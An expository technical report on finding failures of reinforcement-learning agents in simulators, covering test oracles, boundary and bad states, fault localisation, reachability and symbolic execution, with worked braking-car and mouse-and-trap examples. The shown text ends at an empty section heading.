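# Symbolic execution and heuristic state exploration for testing reinforcement-learning agents

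## How a reinforcement-learning agent is tested in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Engineers use it to train agents for video games, walking robots and self-driving cars. An agent that does well on average can still fail badly in a few situations, so testers look for those situations before the agent goes into use. They do much of this in a simulator, where a car can crash repeatedly without doing any real damage.

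### States, actions and traces

Suppose an agent drives a car towards an obstacle and must stop before reaching it. The state consists of the distance to the obstacle in metres and the car's speed in metres per second, so (40, 10) means 40 metres away at 10 metres per second. Once a second, the agent picks one of three actions. Accelerating adds 5 to the speed, coasting leaves it unchanged, and braking subtracts 5. The car then moves for one second at its new speed. The agent earns one point for every metre the car moves forward and loses 100 points if it hits the obstacle.

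This is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) defines such a process by a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a transition function P and a reward function R. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, regardless of how the car got there. On a dry road, braking in (40, 10) always leads to (35, 5). On a wet road, it might lead to (35, 5) with probability 0.9 and, when the brakes fail to grip, to (30, 10) with probability 0.1.

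A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the rule is a neural network, but the car example uses a simpler one: brake if the obstacle is less than 15 metres away, otherwise coast. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trace. Starting from (40, 10) on a dry road, this late-braking policy coasts through (30, 10) and (20, 10) to (10, 10), then brakes to (5, 5) and (5, 0), where the car stops. The trace begins ⟨(40, 10), coast, 10, (30, 10), …⟩ and its rewards add up to 35. A collision would have ended the episode in an unsafe state.

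### What the simulator offers a tester

The simulator, or environment, is the program that computes the next state and the reward. OpenAI Gym, a software library, became the de facto standard interface between simulators and other programs. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes Gym's maintained successor, in which programs use the simulator mainly through two functions. The reset function draws an initial state and returns the first observation. The step function takes an action, computes the next state, and returns a new observation and a reward. An observation can contain less than the state. For example, a car with a distance sensor and no speedometer would observe the distance of 40 but not the speed of 10.

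The step function also returns two flags that a tester has to distinguish. The termination flag means that the episode has reached a state that ends it, such as a collision. The truncation flag usually means that time ran out. If the time limit expires with the car at (5, 20), the episode is truncated without a crash, even though braking could no longer prevent one.

Simulators differ in how much control they give a tester. In Gymnasium, the central class has a reset function that accepts a random seed, which lets a tester repeat a run, and a set of options that vary by environment. The class's reference page, the Farama Foundation's *Env*, lists no method for saving a state and returning to it later. Most environment interfaces do not let the tester define the initial conditions, according to *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026). The paper's tool makes this possible by wrapping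 extra code around the reset and step functions.

Other simulators can return to an earlier state. Genesis World's *Checkpoints and simulation state* describes a call that copies the current state into memory and a reset that writes it back. Such copies are not always complete. *Atari Environments*, the documentation for a set of Atari games, warns that restoring an ordinary cloned state "will not give an identical environment" and lists separate functions for the full state. A tester who picks the wrong function may study a failure that starts from a different state than intended.

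Testers also differ in how much they can see inside the programs. Black-box access lets them choose inputs and observe outputs, while white-box access also lets them read the source code or, for a neural network, the weights. They may have different access to the policy and the simulator, which are separate programs. For example, a company might share its policy's weights but provide only a compiled simulator whose source code testers can't read. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, observe that methods that attack a policy through its internals tend to be slow, and that methods needing only black-box or partial ("grey-box") information carry over more easily from one agent to another. The method used by Tappler and colleagues needs only samples from the simulator and a record of whether each run completed the task, completed part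 of it or violated safety.

### Test cases

A test case for an ordinary program is an input. The choice of input is less obvious for an agent that acts many times in a row, and researchers have settled on two forms.

The first kind of test is a starting configuration. The tester sets up the scene, then watches the agent act in it. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, change nothing after the agent's first action, "to ensure the authenticity of the scenario". A configuration can be quite detailed. One parking test in *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) fixes the target space, the car's position and heading, and which ten spaces other cars already occupy. For the braking car, starting at (40, 20) exposes a failure in the late-braking policy. The car coasts to (20, 20), which is still outside the policy's 15-metre limit, so it coasts again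 and hits the obstacle. If it had braked from the start, it would have stopped with 10 metres to spare.

The second form is a sequence of forced actions. The tester chooses the first few moves and then lets the agent take over. Suppose the car starts at (40, 10) and the tester forces it to accelerate once. It arrives at (25, 15), where the policy takes control. The car then coasts to (10, 15), brakes too late and crashes. Tappler and colleagues test agents for the video game Super Mario Bros. this way, choosing the forced moves so that the agent takes over close to danger, in what they call boundary states. They give the agent 40 steps after it takes over. Because both the game and the agent can behave randomly, they run each test ten times and measure how often the agent fails. They discard a test if the forced moves repeatedly end the episode before the agent takes over.

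Forced actions can reach states that starting configurations may not, and they don't require a function for setting the state. But they can also lead to states the agent would never reach by itself. The late-braking policy never accelerates, so it would never have gone from (40, 10) to (25, 15) without the forced actions. That crash matters only if something else could put the car in that state, such as a human driver who speeds up and then hands over control.

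### The test oracle

A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether a run counts as a failure. For the car, the test fails if the distance reaches zero while the car is moving. Kang and colleagues tested agents in three common environments and estimated each agent's failure rate from 1,000 random configurations. They used the following oracles.

| Environment | What a test case sets | The test fails if | Agent's failure rate |
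|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill) | 2 numbers, of which the study varies the starting position | the car has not reached the top within 200 steps | 1.1% |
| BipedalWalker (a two-legged robot on rough ground) | 15 numbers, including the terrain | the robot falls within 300 steps | 1.6% |
| CARLA (a detailed driving simulator) | 66 numbers, including route, weather and other vehicles | the car collides or has not arrived within 200 steps | 7.2% |

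Kang and colleagues call all of these failures crashes, even when a car is merely slow. Every oracle involves choices like this, and a count of failures means little unless the reader knows what was chosen. Another is the time limit, which Tappler and colleagues advise making considerably longer than the shortest route to an unsafe state, since an agent that crashes just after the limit passes the test.

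An oracle can also report a failure when no policy could have succeeded. For example, no policy can stop a car that starts at (5, 20). Kang and colleagues therefore run a second, very reliable policy on the same configuration and count a failure only if the second policy succeeds. This excludes impossible tests, but also any solvable test that the second policy fails. In CARLA, the second policy fails in 2.5% of random runs.

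For some tasks, nobody can state the right outcome in advance. This is called the oracle problem, and testers often compare two runs to get around it. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a pole that starts more upright should be easier to balance. An agent that balances the pole from the harder start but drops it from the easier one therefore has a fault, even if nobody knows how well a perfect agent would do. Gross and colleagues found over 100 such faults in a single trained policy.

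### Why average reward misses rare failures

The usual way to evaluate an agent is to run it from random starting states and average the rewards. Rare failures are easy to miss this way because they barely change the average. If a safe stop earns the car 35 points and a crash leaves it with −60, then one crash in 1,000 episodes lowers the average from 35 to about 34.9.

Testers who run random episodes may never see a rare failure. If an agent fails once in 1,000 episodes, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 random episodes is 0.999^100, or about 90%. A tester needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *DreamTest* (2026) notes that a single run can take tens of seconds in some simulators. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 episodes would take 25 hours.

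Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that random testing needs at least 1/ε episodes to give confidence that an agent's failure rate is below some small number ε. Their simulated humanoid, trained to stand without falling, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Finding one fall with 95% confidence would have taken over 300,000 episodes, more than all of training. They also used random testing to try to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid, but 36 had never failed by the end, so the test could not rank those 36.

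Across Mario agents at several stages of training, Tappler and colleagues found a correlation of −0.7 between average reward and frequency of failure, so agents with higher rewards tended to fail less. Reward therefore helps testers choose between agents, but it helps much less with finding the situations in which a good agent fails. In Cart Pole, as Lin and colleagues point out, every successful test earns exactly the same reward, so the tester can't use it to tell a near miss from a comfortable success or to decide where to look next.

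### Two ways to search

Symbolic execution, a technique from the mid-1970s, runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) describes how it follows both sides of each branch in the code and records, as a path condition, what the input must satisfy to go that way. If the car starts at an unknown distance d and speed v, the late-braking policy first checks whether d is less than 15. If it is not, the car coasts and its new distance is d − v, so a crash in the first second requires d ≥ 15 and d − v ≤ 0. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying such formulas, could return d = 20 and v = 20. The two inequalities describe every start that crashes in this way, whereas each separate run tests only one start. The method requires white-box access to the simulator's code, and to the policy's code as well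 if the analysis is to cover the agent's own choices.

Heuristic state exploration runs the policy on concrete values. The tester might run it from 50 starting states, score each run by how close the car came to the obstacle, and explore further around the closest calls. The tester can alter those starting states slightly and run the policy again, as in fuzzing, or return to a state in the middle of an episode and try different actions from there. Neither method requires reading the code, and the simulator can be arbitrarily complex. However, the search depends heavily on the score, and if the earlier runs give no sign of a failure, nothing directs the search toward it.

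Software researchers compare such methods by asking whether they are sound and complete, but they use the two words in opposite senses. For Baldoni and colleagues, a sound analysis misses no unsafe input and a complete one raises no false alarms. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues likewise take soundness to mean detecting all possible errors of a certain class. At the 2005 workshop where that paper appeared, Patrice Godefroid urged the field to look for "sound bugs", meaning bugs that can actually occur, according to Reid's summary of *The soundness of bugs is what matters*. University courses still disagree. POSTECH (2026), in South Korea, teaches that every bug a sound algorithm reports is real, while the University of Washington teaches that a sound analysis has no false negatives.

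The disagreement is mostly about what the tool reports. A verifier reports that a program is safe, and if its reports are always correct, it never misses a bug. This is why Yannis Smaragdakis, of the University of Athens, remarked that "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder". A bug finder reports that a program fails, so it never raises a false alarm if its reports are always correct.

This report uses "sound" and "complete" as bug finders do, because the aim is to find failures. A method is sound if every failure it reports can really occur in the simulator. It is complete if it finds a failure whenever one exists within the stated bounds, such as all starts within 100 metres of the obstacle and episodes of up to 20 steps. A search that runs the simulator from permitted starting states is normally sound, because each crash it reports has just happened, but it can report a false failure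 if it restores a damaged or unreachable state. It is not complete, because a failure may occur only in runs it never tried. In theory, exhaustive symbolic execution is both sound and complete for any question an algorithm can settle, but Baldoni and colleagues think it unlikely to scale beyond small applications.

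## Which states come before a failure

A collision usually becomes unavoidable some time before it happens. A tester who looks only at the last state of a failed run sees the crash but not the decision that caused it, which may have come many steps earlier. Earlier states are more informative because they include both those where a better agent would have escaped and those where the collision was already unavoidable.

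### Unsafe, bad and boundary states

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* defines three kinds of state. An unsafe state is a failure, such as a collision, and ends the episode. A state is bad if every policy that starts from it reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad, so the agent can still avoid failure, but at least one action leads to a bad state with a probability above zero.

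The car in the previous section changed speed instantly, once a second. Suppose it now brakes more realistically, losing speed steadily at up to 5 m/s². A car at speed v that brakes at rate b stops after v²/(2b) metres, so from 20 m/s this car needs at least 400/10 = 40 metres. At 39 metres it is in a bad state, because even if it brakes as hard as it can, it reaches the obstacle at about 3 m/s. At exactly 40 metres it can stop just as it touches the obstacle, which the earlier test oracle accepts because the car is no longer moving.

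Suppose also that the agent decides every half second whether to brake or coast. Coasting at 20 m/s for half a second covers 10 metres. From 45 metres, the car would coast to 35 metres and could no longer stop, while from 50 metres it would coast to 40 and could still just stop. The boundary states at this speed are therefore the distances from 40 metres up to, but not including, 50 metres.

These definitions depend only on the simulator, so they are the same for every agent. A failure-preceding state is any state, not yet unsafe, from which the agent under test goes on to fail, so it varies between agents. For example, a policy that starts braking only when the obstacle is 38 metres away or closer always brakes too late at 20 m/s.

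| Distance at 20 m/s | Kind of state | Can any policy avoid the crash? | Does the 38-metre policy crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 40 m | Bad | No | Yes |
| 40 m to just under 50 m | Boundary | Yes, by braking at once | Yes |
| 50 m or more | Neither | Yes | Yes |

Every state in the table comes before a failure under this policy, but the failure is unavoidable only in the first row. Tappler and colleagues therefore hand control to the agent in or near boundary states rather than in bad states, where it cannot avoid failing and the test would not measure how well it learned to be safe. They find the boundary states with a search that backtracks from dead ends.

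Other fields have the same idea under different names. In robotics, *Inevitable Collision States. A Step Towards Safer Robots?* defines a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does. Steven LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* shows that this region grows with the square of the speed. A car travelling at 40 m/s would need 160 metres to stop. LaValle excludes a car stuck in a dead-end alley, because it can stay stopped there without hitting anything. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies the idea to patients, calling a state a dead-end if a bad outcome will follow regardless of treatment.

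### Bugs and faults

Researchers in AI planning, the study of how to choose sequences of actions that reach a goal, define a bug by comparing the tested policy with other policies. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) calls a policy safe in a state if none of its possible runs from there enters an unsafe state, and calls the state safe if at least one such policy exists. A bug is a safe state in which the tested policy is not safe. For the 38-metre policy at 20 m/s, every distance of 40 metres or more is a bug, and 39 metres is not.

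A state can count as a bug in this sense long before the agent makes its mistake. Suppose the car starts at 100 metres. The 38-metre policy coasts in 10-metre steps until it reaches 30 metres, then brakes and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. All seven states from 100 to 40 metres are bugs, although coasting at 100 metres was not a mistake. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a car accelerates towards a wall, and the state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier also counts as a bug.

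They therefore also define a fault, which is a single decision that takes the agent from a safe state to one where safety is no longer guaranteed. The car's only fault is coasting at 40 metres. In a simulator without randomness, a fault is always a wrong move in a boundary state. A fault can come long before the crash. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a network of caves with no way out. The plane may fly on for some time, but the fault was entering the cave, or an earlier turn that made entering it unavoidable.

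Jain and colleagues find faults by working backwards through the states of a failed run and checking whether any policy would have been safe from each one. Their best method found at least one fault in 86% of failed runs, and almost always exactly one. They also ask how many decisions would have to change. The car needs only one change. If it brakes at 40 metres, it is at 30.6 metres half a second later. The 38-metre policy then brakes by itself, and the car stops just in time. Needing only one change suggests a small defect in an otherwise workable policy. Some bugs need many more changes, and a considerable share of the bugs in the study could not be repaired with just one.

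### Computing the bad set backwards

For a small enough problem, a program can list every bad state. It starts with the set of unsafe states and adds each state from which every action leads into the set. It repeats this until a round adds nothing new.

Braking is always the best action for the car, so it is enough to track one distance for each speed. Each round lasts one second, in which a braking car slows from 20 to 15 m/s at an average of 17.5 m/s, so it travels 17.5 metres. It travels 12.5 metres when braking from 15 m/s, 7.5 from 10 and 2.5 from 5. The table gives the distance in metres below which each speed is known to be bad.

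| Round | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 10 | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 22.5 | 40 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 22.5 | 40 |

The first round finds the states that crash within a second, including a car at 15 m/s with less than 12.5 metres left. In the second round, a car at 20 m/s brakes for 17.5 metres and slows to 15 m/s, so the limit for 20 m/s rises to 17.5 + 12.5 = 30 metres. The limit reaches 40 metres in the fourth round, which matches the formula. The fifth round changes nothing, so the program stops.

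The car has only two state variables and a simple rule for the best action, but in general the program has to divide the state space into a grid and work out the answer for every cell. With 100 cells per dimension, the grid has 10^8 cells for four state variables and 10^30 for 15, the number of variables that describe a starting configuration of the BipedalWalker robot.

In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) compute such sets on a single graphics card. A four-dimensional problem with 51 cells per dimension, or about 6.8 million cells, takes 0.22 seconds. At the same rate per cell, 10^30 cells would take about 10^15 years. Weekly and Bayen state that their work leaves the exponential growth unchanged. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the practical limit for grids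 is roughly five or six state variables. Neural networks can approximate the bad set in higher dimensions, but Weekly and Bayen note that such approximations are harder to certify. A tester who relies on one may excuse an avoidable failure because the network wrongly marked the state as bad.

### When failure is likely but not certain

The definitions are harder to apply when the simulator is random. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s on an icy road, 40 metres from an obstacle, and its brakes have a 1% chance of gripping. If they grip, the car stops in time, and otherwise it slides into the obstacle. The best possible policy is to brake, and it still has a 99% chance of crashing.

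Suppose an agent has at most a 1% chance of avoiding a crash, and coasting would make the crash certain. The agent is in a boundary state. The state is not bad, because a crash from a bad state is certain whatever the agent does. Even the best agent would crash about 99 times in 100 from there, so a tester might wrongly blame it. Jain and colleagues would not call the state a bug, because no policy can guarantee safety from it. But by the same definition, they would not count it as a bug if an agent coasted and gave up the 1% chance.

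*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011) describes a two-stage version of the backward computation for random environments, which shows where the two definitions differ. The first stage starts from the unsafe states and keeps adding states in which every action has some chance of leading into the set. The result contains every state where no policy can guarantee safety, including the icy one. The second stage removes any state with an action that has some chance of leading out of the set, and repeats until nothing changes. This removes the icy state, because braking might work. The remaining states form the bad set. Both stages consider only whether each transition is possible, not how likely it is, so a 1% chance of escape counts as much as a 99% chance.

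Whether a state is bad also depends on the time limit. Suppose every second of driving carries an unavoidable 0.1% risk of a crash and the episode never ends. A crash eventually happens with probability 1, so every state is bad from the start. If the episode stops after 200 seconds, the risk is about 18% and none of the starting states is bad. Tappler and colleagues use a definition with no time limit, although their tests have one.

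Defining failing states by a probability threshold is often more useful than requiring certainty. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) lets the tester choose a minimum probability of staying safe, and a state counts as failing if even the best available policy falls below it. With a minimum of 0.9, the icy state fails, because braking leaves a probability of only 0.01 and coasting leaves 0. The method also ranks states by how much the decision matters, measured as the largest difference between two actions in the best safety probability still achievable afterwards. The icy state therefore scores 0.01. On a dry road the same state scores 1, since braking is safe and coasting is fatal. A tester who can run only a few tests would rightly start with the dry road. However, computing these scores requires a complete model of the environment with its probabilities,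 which few complex simulators provide.

### When the agent cannot see everything

All of these definitions compare the agent with policies that know the full state, but real agents often observe only part of it. Suppose an obstacle stands in one of two lanes, fog hides which one, and the car is too close to stop but can still change lanes. Neither possible state is bad, because a policy that knew the state would choose the free lane. An agent that sees only fog receives the same observation in both states, so if it always responds to an observation in the same way, it must crash in one of them. That crash is a bug under the planning definition, but training could not remove it by changing what the agent does at that point. The agent should have slowed down when it entered the fog.

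Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent observes everything. Tappler and colleagues' tests still run under partial observation, but someone has to decide whether the agent or the sensor caused a failure.

The bad set can account for the agent's incomplete information if it is computed over the information the agent has. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) does this for robots that estimate their state from noisy sensors, by treating the estimate and its uncertainty together as the state. Paudel and Borquez explain that checking only the best estimate against an ordinary bad set is not enough, because the true state may already be bad when the estimate is not, and the size of the error changes as new measurements arrive. In simulation, their method removed nearly all of the collisions that occurred when the robot treated its estimate as its true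 state.

For n hidden variables, the method tracks n estimates and n(n+1)/2 numbers that describe their uncertainty. Four hidden variables therefore require 14 dimensions, and a grid with 100 cells per dimension grows from 10^8 cells to 10^28. Paudel and Borquez use a neural network instead of a grid. Their guarantee covers each moment separately, not the run as a whole, so a small risk at each moment can still add up over a long episode.

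### Telling avoidable failures from unavoidable ones

A tester who cannot compute the bad set still needs to know which failures are the agent's fault. The tester could check whether the best policy also fails, but anyone able to find that policy would hardly need the trained agent. One check that takes less computation is to run the second policy that Kang and colleagues use, and another is to compare the agent with itself.

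*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) bases this second check on pairs of states in which one, called a relaxation, is easier than the other. For example, removing a car from a busy road creates a relaxation, since any series of moves that avoided a crash before will still avoid one. If the agent succeeds from the harder state but fails from the easier one, the failure was avoidable.

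Let F(s) be the probability that the tested policy fails from state s, and F\*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from s. If t is an easier version of s, then F\*(t) ≤ F\*(s). Suppose the agent fails more often from t than from s. Then F(t) > F(s) ≥ F\*(s) ≥ F\*(t), so some policy fails less often from t than the agent does. The tester can conclude this without finding that policy or computing F\*.

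Suppose a car again decides every half second whether to brake, and brakes only at 42 metres or closer. Starting at 41 metres and 20 m/s, it brakes immediately and stops with a metre to spare. Starting at 45 metres and the same speed, which is easier because it has more room, it coasts to 35 metres and crashes. The two runs prove, without any calculation of stopping distances, that the crash from 45 metres was avoidable. The Cart Pole test described earlier, which compares more upright poles with less upright ones, relies on the same reasoning.

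Eniser and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated tasks. In Highway, a driving game simple enough to compute the right answers, their oracle identified an average of 553.2 of the 588.7 bugs among the test states. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, a separate search showed that at least half of the agent's failures in the test states were unavoidable. Counting every failure there as a bug would have given at least twice the true number of bugs.

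The oracle can need many simulator runs in a random environment. Eniser and colleagues estimate each failure probability from 50 runs and try up to 500 harder versions of a state, so a state for which they find no proof of a bug takes about 25,000 runs. A variant that needs fewer runs fixes the simulator's random seed and compares single runs. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes tests repeatable in much the same way, by defining a test case as a state and a key that determines all the simulator's random events. But the result under a single seed can be misleading. For example, changing lanes may be the right decision on average and still cause a crash under one seed, in which another car happens to appear. This mattered little in LunarLander, where 98% of the bugs reported by the single-run variant were also bugs across many seeds. In Highway, the variant found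 far fewer bugs because it skips any state that the agent happens to survive under the chosen seed.

The argument also depends on the easier state really being easier. Removing a car from the Highway game clearly makes it easier, because the other cars never change speed or lane. The case is less clear for BipedalWalker, where Eniser and colleagues assume that smoother ground is easier to walk on. The changes must also be small, because an agent that struggles in one state will probably fail in a much harder one, and comparing the two then proves nothing.

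This oracle can miss a consistently bad agent. The 38-metre policy crashes from every distance at 20 m/s, so moving the obstacle closer never produces a success to compare with. Jain and colleagues' method would catch this policy because it searches directly for a safe alternative. It tries each action in turn, follows all of its possible outcomes, and accepts the action only if every outcome can be kept safe. From 45 metres, it would soon find that braking works. The alternative only has to stay out of unsafe states, not earn rewards or reach the goal, which makes the search much easier than finding an optimal policy. For almost all of the test states, the search determined whether a safe alternative existed in a fraction of a second, but the tests used fairly small planning and control problems. The search also needs a model that lists every possible outcome of an action, whereas a black-box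 simulator returns only one outcome at a time.

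## How symbolic execution explores an environment program

Symbolic execution runs a simulator's code on symbols, so a tester can look for every state that leads to a failure instead of trying states one at a time.

### Running a program on symbols

*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) starts with a program that adds three numbers. The program returns 9 when given 1, 3 and 5, and a + b + c when given the symbols a, b and c. One symbolic run therefore shows that it adds any three numbers correctly.

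A symbolic execution engine keeps two records as it works through the code. The symbolic store holds the current value of each variable, written as a formula over the input symbols. The path condition holds the restrictions on the inputs, and it begins as "true" because there are none yet. An assignment changes only the store. For example, if the variable x holds the symbol X, the line x = x + 1 changes its entry to X + 1.

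At an if statement, the engine rewrites the test in terms of the input symbols and compares it with the path condition. Suppose x holds X + 1 and the program tests whether x < 10. If the path condition already contains X < 5, the test must succeed, and the engine continues down the true branch. If the path condition leaves both outcomes possible, the engine splits into two copies. One copy adds X + 1 < 10 to its path condition, the other adds X + 1 ≥ 10, and both continue independently. According to the review article *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing*, experiments on medium-sized applications often found that fewer than 20% of the tests involving a symbol could go both ways.

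The splits form an execution tree whose leaves are completed paths. King points out that every leaf has at least one real input that follows its path, because the engine never enters a branch whose path condition no input can satisfy. He also points out that no input belongs to two leaves, because any two paths separate at a test that is true on one and false on the other.

### One move in a room with a trap

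*Symbolic State Partitioning for Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaffari, Varshosaz and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a small environment program. A mouse starts at (1, 1), the bottom-left corner of a 10 × 10 room. A trap is at (10, 1), the bottom-right corner, and cheese is just above it at (10, 2). The mouse moves one unit up, down, left or right, and the walls stop it. It earns 0 for reaching the cheese, −1000 for entering the trap and −1 for any other move. Reaching either the cheese or the trap ends the episode.

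Ghaffari and colleagues make the mouse's position symbolic and run the program once for each action. For a move to the right, the code amounts to this:

```
reward = -1
if x < 10:
    x = x + 1
if x == 10:
    if y == 2:
        reward = 0        # cheese
    elif y == 1:
        reward = -1000    # trap
```

The engine starts with x holding X and y holding Y. The path into the trap builds up as follows.

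| Line of code | x now holds | Added to the path condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | X | Nothing |
| x < 10 succeeds | X | X < 10 |
| x = x + 1 | X + 1 | Nothing |
| x == 10 succeeds | X + 1 | X + 1 = 10 |
| y == 2 fails | X + 1 | Y ≠ 2 |
| y == 1 succeeds | X + 1 | Y = 1 |

The complete path condition is X < 10 ∧ X + 1 = 10 ∧ Y ≠ 2 ∧ Y = 1, where ∧ means "and". The engine passes it to an SMT solver. The second part gives X = 9 and the last gives Y = 1, and these values also satisfy the other two parts. The solver therefore returns (9, 1), which is one move to the left of the trap. This is a boundary state because moving right is fatal and moving up is safe.

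Random testing would rarely find this state. If the mouse could stand only at whole-number positions, one random start in 100 would land on (9, 1). But Ghaffari and colleagues let the position be any real number, so a random start has practically no chance of landing exactly there.

The other paths for a move to the right come from the same tests with different outcomes.

| Path condition | Example start | Result | Reward |
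|---|---|---|---|
| X < 10 ∧ X + 1 = 10 ∧ Y = 2 | (9, 2) | Reaches the cheese | 0 |
| X < 10 ∧ X + 1 = 10 ∧ Y ≠ 2 ∧ Y = 1 | (9, 1) | Enters the trap | −1000 |
| X < 10 ∧ X + 1 = 10 ∧ Y ≠ 2 ∧ Y ≠ 1 | (9, 7) | Reaches the wall | −1 |
| X < 10 ∧ X + 1 ≠ 10 | (4, 7) | Moves right | −1 |
| X ≥ 10 ∧ X = 10 ∧ Y = 2 | (10, 2) | Stays on the cheese | 0 |
| X ≥ 10 ∧ X = 10 ∧ Y ≠ 2 ∧ Y = 1 | (10, 1) | Stays in the trap | −1000 |
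| X ≥ 10 ∧ X = 10 ∧ Y ≠ 2 ∧ Y ≠ 1 | (10, 7) | Stays at the wall | −1 |

Moving left produces two paths. The mouse either moves or is already at the left wall, and in both cases it cannot end up at x = 10, so the engine never branches on the cheese or the trap. Moving up produces five paths and moving down six, which brings the total to 20 for starts inside the room.

Four of the 20 paths earn −1000, but only one is a real failure. Of the other three, two start in the trap and one moves down into it from the cheese, where the episode would already have ended. The tester has to exclude these three by adding a condition that the episode is still running.

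The path conditions can also reveal mistakes in the simulator. A mouse at (9.5, 1) satisfies X < 10 ∧ X + 1 ≠ 10, so the program moves it to X = 10.5, past the trap and out of the room. This can't happen to a mouse that starts at (1, 1) and moves one unit at a time, so the rest of this section uses whole-number positions.

The size of the tree depends on the conditions the code checks, not on the number of states. Ghaffari and colleagues combined the path conditions for all four actions, which divided the room into 51 regions whether it was 10, 100 or 1,000 units wide. A grid with a cell for every position would have 10,000 times as many cells in the largest room as in the smallest.

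### Loops and random draws

The engine treats each pass through a loop as another if statement. One copy leaves the loop, while the other runs the loop's code again and returns to the test. King illustrates this with a program that raises x to the power y by repeated multiplication. If y is a symbol, one copy leaves the loop with the result 1 when y < 1, the next with x when y = 1, the next with x² when y = 2, and so on without end. Testers therefore limit the number of passes, the length of a path or the running time.

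A random draw has no known value when the engine reaches it, so the engine gives it a new symbol. Suppose the floor is slippery, and the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and makes the mouse slide two units instead of one if the number is below 0.1. The engine calls the draw U₁, adds 0 ≤ U₁ ≤ 1 to the path condition and splits the path at the test. One sliding path ends in the trap if U₁ < 0.1, X + 2 = 10 and Y = 1, and a solver might return the start (8, 1) with U₁ = 0.05. The draw for the next move needs its own symbol, U₂. If the engine reused U₁, the mouse would have to slide on both moves or neither, and the engine would miss the paths where it slides on only one.

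The solver can choose the random draws as freely as it chooses the start, so its answer shows that a failure is possible but not how likely it is. *Symbolic Execution for Randomized Programs* (2022) describes an engine that separates the symbols for random draws from those for the start and records the probability distribution behind each draw. Such an engine could calculate that a mouse moving right from (8, 1) has a 10% chance of sliding into the trap. *Symbolic Semantics for Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proves that symbolic execution handles randomized programs correctly, including those that draw from continuous distributions.

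### Several moves

Ghaffari and colleagues analyse one move at a time because they want to group similar states for training, not search for failures. They acknowledge that this reveals little about a task like Cart Pole, where the important behaviour develops over a series of decisions. A tester can extend the analysis by running the step function again on the store left by the previous move. After one move to the right, the store holds (X + 1, Y), and after two it holds (X + 2, Y). The path condition collects the tests from both moves, and the number of paths can multiply with every step.

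If the engine tries every pair of actions, it finds three ways into the trap in exactly two moves. The mouse can move right twice from (8, 1), or down and then right from (9, 2). It can also start at (9, 1), try to move down, be blocked by the wall, and then move right. These paths show how some agent could fail. To find out how a particular agent fails, the engine also has to run the policy's code, so that the state determines each action.

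Suppose the policy moves right whenever x < 10 and otherwise moves down. From the second row or higher, the mouse reaches the right wall and then follows it down to the cheese. From the bottom row, it walks straight into the trap. The path that fails after two moves has these conditions:

- X < 10, so the policy moves right.
- X + 1 ≠ 10, so the mouse has not yet reached the wall.
- X + 1 < 10, so the policy moves right again.
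- X + 2 = 10, Y ≠ 2 and Y = 1, so the mouse enters the trap.

The solver returns (8, 1). The simulator's own test of whether x < 10 causes no further splits, because the policy has already made the same test. The path that fails after three moves starts at (7, 1), and the one that fails after nine starts at (1, 1), where the mouse normally begins.

The same query works for any simulator and policy whose code the engine can read. Let I(s) mean that an episode may start in state s, E(s) that the episode ends in s, and U(s) that s is unsafe. Let π be the policy and uₜ the random draws at step t. To find a failure after exactly k steps, the solver looks for a starting state s₀ and draws u₀, …, uₖ₋₁ such that:

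```
I(s₀)
not E(sₜ)                        for t = 0, …, k − 1
sₜ₊₁ = step(sₜ, π(sₜ), uₜ)        for t = 0, …, k − 1
U(sₖ)
```

The tester repeats this for k = 1, 2, …, T to cover every failure within T steps. Each solution consists of a failure-preceding state and the random draws that lead from it to the failure.

Bounded model checking, a closely related method, gives the solver the whole k-step query as one formula, whereas symbolic execution usually builds a separate, simpler formula for each path. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes using bounded model checking on Aurora, an agent that controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. In one example, the agent could reach an unwanted state only after three steps, so checking only one or two steps would have missed it.

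### What an exhausted tree establishes

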